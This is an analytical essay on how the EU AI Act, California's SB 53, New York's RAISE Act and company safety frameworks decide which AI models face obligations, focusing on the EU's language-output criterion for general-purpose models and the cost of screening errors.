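The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation they set out. In spring 2026, the Commission's policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still presented the July 2025 guidelines with the criterion unchanged. The EU amended the Act itself that May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the amendment to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national governance. The main change it describes is a postponement of the rules for high-risk systems.

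### Testing generality directly

The Commission could have tried to measure generality instead of inferring it. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do so in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They started from 14 kinds of cognitive ability and chose four they considered essential for a general-purpose model: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Language belongs mainly to the second, so under this approach a model that could only understand and write well would show competence in one of the four domains.

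To measure each ability, they recommend a procedure called ADeLe:

1. A language model uses a written scale to rate how much each test question demands of each ability. The existing set has more than 16,000 questions.
2. The model under assessment answers the questions.
3. For each ability and level of demand, the testers set aside any question that demands more than that level of some other ability.
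4. The model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

Van Dijk and colleagues pointed out that a written reasoning test also measures skill with words. In the third step, testers therefore leave a question out of the score for easy logic if it needs little logic but is very hard to read. This only partly separates reasoning from reading, since a model still has to read the remaining questions.

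Burden and colleagues then compare several ways to average the four scores, without choosing one. Two invented models show why the choice matters for a fluent system with few other abilities.

| Invented model | Comprehension and expression | Each of the other three | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good with words | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
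| Even | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the models equally because strength in language offsets weakness elsewhere. The harmonic mean gives much more weight to low scores. A regulator worried about mistaking fluency for generality would prefer the harmonic mean or require a minimum score in each domain.

Burden and colleagues call their procedure a "gold standard", and it matches the legal definition better than the Commission's criterion does. But a provider would have to run a large set of tests and someone would have to set thresholds, whereas any provider can immediately tell whether its model produces text. The Commission has left open the option of using benchmarks later, and says it will keep looking for criteria that smaller organisations can apply easily.

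### Duties at entry and the tier for systemic risk

How much a wrong classification matters depends on the duties it brings. The European Commission lists the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The duties take real work, but most of it is paperwork, some of which a responsible developer would have done anyway.

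The more demanding duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks these providers must address.

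The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the entry threshold. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power. RTR, Austria's communications regulator, summarises what the Commission may consider, including the model's benchmark results, the number of tasks it can do without further training, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many businesses use it.

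This second test applies only to models that already count as general-purpose, and language output matters to it only for that reason. If a company used 10²⁶ operations to train a system that only designs proteins, the system would meet neither the language condition nor the definition's requirement of generality. The rules on systemic risk would therefore not apply to it, however dangerous its designs. The criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, but they too apply only to general-purpose models. This gap comes more from the Act's focus on generality than from the Commission's choice of language as a sign of it. Other laws may cover such a system.

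Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in February that the Commission had tentatively planned a legal act for 2026 that could revise the 10²⁵ threshold. Researchers have also proposed using test results to identify the most capable models. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would do this by reducing scores on a varied set of benchmarks to a few underlying measures, much as Ruan and colleagues did.

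The Commission has been able to enforce both sets of duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office can commission evaluations of a model and, in extreme cases, order its provider to withdraw it from the market.

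The EU's first prominent inquiries have been about what models did. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, who object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, a check that is unnecessary for a declaration that a model generates text.

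### Computing power and revenue in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The model must also be trained on broad data and designed for generality of output, but the law does not mention language. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

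New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses both computing power and revenue as criteria. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Revenue indicates how easily a company can afford to comply and perhaps how many people use its products. It does not measure what a model can do, so a small company with a very dangerous model would escape the heaviest duties. Computing power is closer to capability, but as training methods improve, developers can reach the same level of ability with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold will miss models that it would once have caught. Neither measure depends on how well a model writes, so neither could lead a regulator to mistake fluency for capability.

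### What company thresholds measure

The capability thresholds in leading AI companies' own policies come closer than any of these laws to measuring a dangerous ability itself.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

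This evidence is about the pace of results, so a model could not influence it by writing well. But outsiders cannot fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The decision also rests partly on a forecast, which is reasonable if the precautions take time to prepare.

The most direct evidence that a model has reached OpenAI's "critical" level in cybersecurity, as GPT-6 Astra did, is an attack that works. A plausible written account would not be enough, because a fluent model could describe an attack that fails.

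The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a critical level for models that would help attackers enough to substantially increase the damage from major cyberattacks. The company also sets a lower alert threshold so that it has warning before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well enough on a set of hacking challenges to pass the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level. The challenges have definite solutions, but someone still has to judge how much a model that solves them would help a real attacker.

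| Law or policy | What brings a model or developer within it | Role of language output |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ operations, and language, or images or video from text | One of two conditions |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Only through the entry test |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | None |
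| New York, RAISE Act | Computing power and revenue | None |
| Anthropic, AI research | Faster AI progress, observed or expected | None |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems | None |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Substantial help with major cyberattacks | None |

Tests of this kind are expensive, and each covers one danger. Nobody could run them all on every released model, so regulators need a way to decide which models to examine first.

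### Screening a thousand models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability. A regulator flags every model that generates language, which means 900 of the 1,000, including 18 of the 20.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates language (flagged) | 18 | 882 | 900 | 2% |
| Does not (not flagged) | 2 | 98 | 100 | 2% |
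| All models | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

The screen flags 90 percent of the dangerous models (18 of 20) and 90 percent of the harmless ones (882 of 980). The likelihood ratio is (18 ÷ 20) ÷ (882 ÷ 980), which is exactly 1. A regulator who chose 900 of the 1,000 models at random would also expect to catch 18 dangerous ones.

The cost of flagging a harmless model depends on what the provider must then do. Suppose that filling in a form costs a provider €20,000, while a full set of safety evaluations and security measures costs €2 million. Requiring the form for all 900 models would cost €18 million. Requiring the full set would cost €1.8 billion, including €1.76 billion for harmless models. Small developers might give up on useful products, and the regulator's staff would have to read 882 sets of results that showed nothing alarming.

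A duty is worth its cost if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, *H* is the harm that the duty would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the duty. With *p* at 2 percent, the harm has to be more than 50 times the cost. The form is worthwhile if it prevents at least €1 million of harm for each dangerous model, and the full set only if it prevents at least €100 million.

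Suppose the regulator adds a second stage, using the forms to arrange a direct test of the dangerous ability. The test catches 17 of the 18 dangerous models and wrongly flags 44 of the 882 others. The expensive duties now fall on 61 models, 28 percent of which are dangerous. The duties are worthwhile if they prevent about €7 million of harm each. The cheap first filter does no harm here because it does not directly trigger anything costly.

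The language criterion has still missed two dangerous models, and if those two could help someone start an epidemic, they might matter more than all the unnecessary paperwork. Finding them would mean testing all 100 models that generate no language, which is 50 tests for each dangerous model. Testing the 900 language models also takes 50 tests for each dangerous one, so a regulator who thinks those worth testing should test the others as well. In practice, there are better ways to find specialist models than testing all of them. For example, a regulator could start by asking which ones developers had trained on biological sequences or computer networks.

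The European criterion is meant to identify general models rather than dangerous ones, and language output is somewhat better evidence of generality than of danger. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 models are general and that all 300 generate language. Learning that a model generates language then raises the probability that it is general only from 30 percent to 33, while learning that it doesn't lowers the probability to zero. Language output therefore rules out 100 models, but picking out the 300 general ones from the remaining 900 requires another criterion, which in the European test is mainly the threshold for computing power.

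### The case for keeping the language criterion

The best argument for the European criterion is that it is easy to apply. A provider doesn't need a benchmark to tell whether its model generates language, and the Commission can confirm it in minutes. They are unlikely to disagree, and a developer could hardly disguise a chatbot's output to escape the law. The broadest models so far all meet the criterion, so at present it probably excludes few that belong in scope. If it includes a transcription program by mistake, the provider can point to the exception, and if the provider does not, the main result is some unneeded documentation.

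The argument is strongest for these entry duties. It would not justify making language output a trigger for the higher tier's evaluations and security measures, where each mistake is much more serious and what matters is what a model could do. It also would not justify ignoring a system because it does not produce language. The Act's exception for broadly capable models that fail the criterion covers part of the risk of overlooking such systems, but someone has to notice the model first, and its provider has little reason to report it.

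The criterion also depends on how companies build AI now. If a developer trained a broadly capable system on video or robot movements, or connected a language model to machinery so that it produced only actions, the system's output would be a worse guide to its generality. The Commission could consider what a model was trained on as well as what it produces. This would add little work for providers, who already have to document their training data, and would bring the test closer to the Commission's reason for choosing language.
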